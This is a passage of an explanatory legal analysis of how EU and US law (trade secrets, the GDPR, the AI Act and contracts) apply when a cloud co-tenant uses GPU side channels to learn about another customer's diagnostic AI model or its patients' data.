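The owner's reading is stronger on whether the spying was improper, because a neighbour who deliberately records a victim's activity avoids the cost of research, just as the Christophers' client did. The spy's reading is stronger on whether the owner took enough care. The 1970 opinion treats the two questions as one, but the current US statute lists reasonable measures and improper means separately. A court could therefore find the spying improper and still rule that the owner had no trade secret.

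The case has limited authority. The judges were predicting how Texas courts would rule, and they decided only that DuPont could sue on the facts it alleged. The federal statute did not cover such claims until much later.

DuPont also had much better evidence than a cloud customer would. Its employees saw the plane and identified the photographers by that afternoon, whereas a spying co-tenant leaves no comparable trace. Before issuing a pretrial order, an EU court can require evidence that the secret exists, that the applicant controls it and that someone has acquired it unlawfully or is about to. EU countries can give owners at most six years to sue and decide when that period starts, so an owner who discovers the spying late may have lost the right to sue.

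### Who is responsible for a clinic's images?

Suppose a skin clinic sends photographs of its patients to a software company, which runs a diagnostic model on a rented share of a GPU. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) divides responsibility according to who makes the decisions. The clinic is the controller because it decides why and how to use the images. The software company is a processor because it handles them on the clinic's behalf, and the cloud operator is normally another processor working for the company.

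These roles can change. If the software company keeps the images to improve its own product, it becomes a controller for that purpose. A neighbour who extracts information about patients becomes a controller of whatever personal data they collect, and would struggle to find a lawful basis for holding it. All this is fairly settled. Storing images and running computations on them count as processing, so an operator has duties even if it never looks at them.

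Article 35 of the GDPR requires the clinic to carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for patients. The regulation gives large-scale use of health data as an example. A clinic with thousands of patients should expect to need an assessment, though a single doctor's practice may not. The GDPR doesn't mention side channels, so how fully the assessment must cover them is a matter of judgement. At a minimum, the clinic should find out who else uses the hardware and what they could learn from sharing it.

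### How much security is enough?

The main judgment on the GDPR's security requirements is *Case C-340/21 Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), from the EU's Court of Justice. *A Closer Look at the GDPR’s Security Requirements* (2024), a law-journal note, calls it the first to deal specifically with them. In July 2019, news reports revealed that attackers had broken into the computers of Bulgaria's tax agency and published personal data online. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred sued. The claimant in this case asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone would misuse her data or blackmail her.

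The Court has settled that a breach doesn't by itself prove poor security. Articles 5 and 32 of the GDPR require appropriate protection, and the Court reads the regulation as a system for managing risk, not eliminating it. But it has also settled that the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate, and that a court must examine their substance, including how the controller applied them and what effect they had.

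A national court has to assess security in two stages. It first identifies the risks, including how likely and serious they are, and then asks whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art, the cost and the kind of processing.

The likelihood of a side-channel attack on the clinic is probably low, because a spy has to arrange so much beforehand. The harm could still be serious, since a leaked diagnosis can affect a patient's job or relationships.

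The clinic would struggle to defend processing health images on a GPU it shares with strangers through plain time slicing, since NVIDIA's warning is public and better arrangements are on sale. A separate MIG instance is easier to defend because most of the leaks researchers have found between instances revealed which model was running or how busy it was. A whole GPU is safer still, and the extra cost may be reasonable for health images but too much for a service that handles only weather data.

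The state of the art limits what the law can require. For example, a clinic can't use the protections AMD plans for its Zen 5 processors until the software of the clinic's provider supports them. But the clinic has to keep up with such changes, because Article 24 requires controllers to review and update their measures where necessary.

A clinic could defend itself better with a short record, written before any incident, that names the known leaks, explains why they reveal little about its patients and gives the price of the alternatives. It can't win just by quoting NVIDIA's promise that MIG isolates programs, because a patient's lawyer could cite Gu and colleagues' paper in reply.

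If the clinic fails to prove that its security was appropriate, it may have to compensate patients. The CJEU's press release *Cybercrime* (2023) explains that fear of misuse can itself count as damage if it results from an infringement of the GDPR. Even if a criminal carried out the attack, the clinic has to prove that it was in no way responsible for the damage to avoid liability.

### Is a leaked diagnosis personal data?

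Whether a leaked result is personal data depends on what else the spy knows. Suppose the spy learns only that a picture processed at 10:42 showed melanoma. A stranger in another country probably couldn't identify the patient from this, but someone who saw a colleague enter the clinic at 10:40 might learn of the colleague's illness.

The Court of Justice took a similar approach in a case about a failed Spanish bank, Banco Popular. According to the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), an EU body collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The EU's data-protection supervisor argued that the comments were still personal data no matter who held them, because the EU body could match the codes to people.

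The Court disagreed, holding that coded data may not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. The full judgment, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, requires that the recipient be unable to undo the coding or to identify people by other means, such as comparing the data with other records. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, a case note by Chiara (2025), describes this as a relative view of personal data.

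The CJEU's *Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court said that regulation's definition of personal data is essentially the same as the GDPR's. The dispute isn't over, because the Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

The clinic can use this ruling to reduce the risk by sending close-up pictures of moles under codes and keeping the list of names to itself. The software company may then be unable to identify anyone. A picture of a face is different, because many people could recognise it without a name. In both cases the clinic has the list, so the pictures remain personal data in its hands and it still has to protect them.

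It is less clear how the ruling applies to a spy. The Court said that a means of identification isn't reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate effort. A legal prohibition may restrain Deloitte, but it gives little reassurance about a neighbour on the same hardware who is already spying. It is sensible to consider what such a person could do in practice, though the Court wasn't dealing with attackers.

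The Court also reaffirmed that impersonal data can become personal when a controller makes it available to someone who can identify the people concerned. That rule covers deliberate sharing, so applying it to a leak through hardware would extend it.

### Is the inference a breach, and who would know?

The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes a breach of security that leads to unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data. A provider could argue that a side-channel leak doesn't meet this definition, because the attacker never opened the image and the memory protection worked as designed.

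The opposite argument is stronger where the spy learns an identifiable patient's diagnosis. The Court reads "any information" in the definition of personal data broadly, and a diagnosis is information about the patient whether the spy copied it from a file or inferred it from delays. The harm to the patient is the same either way. However, neither judgment settles the question.

Many leaks would not count as breaches. For example, a neighbour who learns only that the GPU was busy at 10:42 learns nothing about a particular patient. A research paper describing a new leak is not evidence that a breach has occurred, though the clinic may have to review its security in response.

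If there is a breach, Article 33 requires the clinic to tell the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Article 34 requires the clinic to tell the patients too if the risk to them is high. The software company, as a processor, must tell the clinic of any breach without undue delay.

All these duties depend on someone noticing the attack. The clinic and its provider may never notice it, so the clinic could suffer a serious breach and never have to report it. They might learn of the attack from a detector, a whistleblower, or police who find the patients' data on the spy's computer. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, considers a controller aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. A single alarm from a detector that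 is usually wrong would hardly meet that standard, but it should prompt an investigation.

The EU may soon relax the reporting rule. Article 33 of the GDPR still gives controllers 72 hours to report a breach, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* by the security company Bright Defense. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would give them 96 hours and require reports only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, according to Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification*. Controllers would probably still have to report a leaked diagnosis, which is likely to be high-risk, but they might not have to report vaguer leaks.

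The Commission also proposed to rewrite the definition of personal data. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, shows the proposed definition alongside the current one. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition and add standards for coded data. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so none of these changes is law yet.

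### When the weights contain personal data

Stolen weights may also raise a data-protection problem, because models can memorise parts of their training data. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data from it, directly or by querying it.

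If the clinic's diagnostic model fails that test, anyone who steals the weights also obtains personal data, and the clinic or the software company may have to report a breach in addition to suing over a trade secret. If the model passes, the GDPR does not cover the weights themselves, though the theft may still be a trade-secret matter.

Side channels complicate the test because a developer who checks only a model's answers would miss what its timing reveals. Kalyanapu and colleagues could often tell from a model's timing whether a record was in its training data, without relying on the model's answers. The EDPB's opinion refers to attacks that reveal whether a person's data was used for training, so one can reasonably argue that the developer should consider the hardware too. But that is an interpretation, and the EDPB's opinions guide national authorities without binding the courts.

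### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act also imposes security duties, mainly on the companies that develop AI systems and models. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, to protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that it came into force on 27 July, six days before many of those rules were due to apply. The dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

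| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 55, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 15, stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in employment or credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

If the clinic's diagnostic model is a high-risk medical device, Article 15 of the AI Act won't apply to it until August 2028, but the GDPR already does. On 2 August 2026, authorities gained powers to enforce the AI Act rules that already applied, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that actual enforcement depends on whether each country has set up its authority.

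Article 15 applies only partly to side channels. It mainly addresses outsiders who alter how a system behaves, for example by poisoning its training data, whereas a co-tenant who only observes a side channel doesn't alter the system. But the article also lists "confidentiality attacks" among the threats that developers must address where appropriate, and using a side channel to learn a patient's diagnosis plausibly counts as one.

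Article 55 of the EU AI Act is easier to apply to shared hardware because it covers the infrastructure as well as the model. A developer can rent hardware under it but remains responsible for adequate protection. For the largest models, an authority would probably worry more about stolen passwords and direct copying than about side channels.

Official technical standards could make these duties more precise, since a high-risk system that follows them is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and were still preparing the rest. Developers therefore have no official European standard under the Act for judging whether a MIG instance is enough.

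### Contracts and certificates

The GDPR requires a contract between the clinic and the software company, which must cover security, help with breaches and the use of other processors. The clinic can also use the contract to settle matters the law leaves open. For example, the clinic could require the company to use a whole GPU or a separate MIG instance, to ask before changing that arrangement, and to pass on warnings about newly discovered leaks. The company would then need matching promises from its cloud provider.

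A general promise of "isolation" is less useful, because chip makers exclude many side channels from their own promises. A provider that promises only what the chip makers promise could claim it kept its promise even if another customer on the same hardware learned something through one of those channels.

Cloud providers' contracts can also forbid customers to spy on one another. Such a term would help a victim in a trade-secret case, because the EU directive's protection for observing and testing a product doesn't cover people who have a valid duty not to acquire the secret. The directive doesn't say to whom a person must owe this duty, though the spy might object that they owe it to the provider, not the victim. The provider would have to word the ban carefully, because customers need to time their own programs, and those timings often show when another customer is using the hardware heavily.

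The GDPR allows a controller to rely on approved certification schemes and codes of conduct as evidence of good security, but that evidence isn't conclusive. ISO 27001, a security certificate that companies often cite, covers how an organisation manages security risks. Two providers could both hold it even if one rents out whole GPUs and the other lets different customers take turns on the same one. The clinic therefore still has to ask how its provider divides the hardware, and keep the answer in case it has to justify its choice in court.
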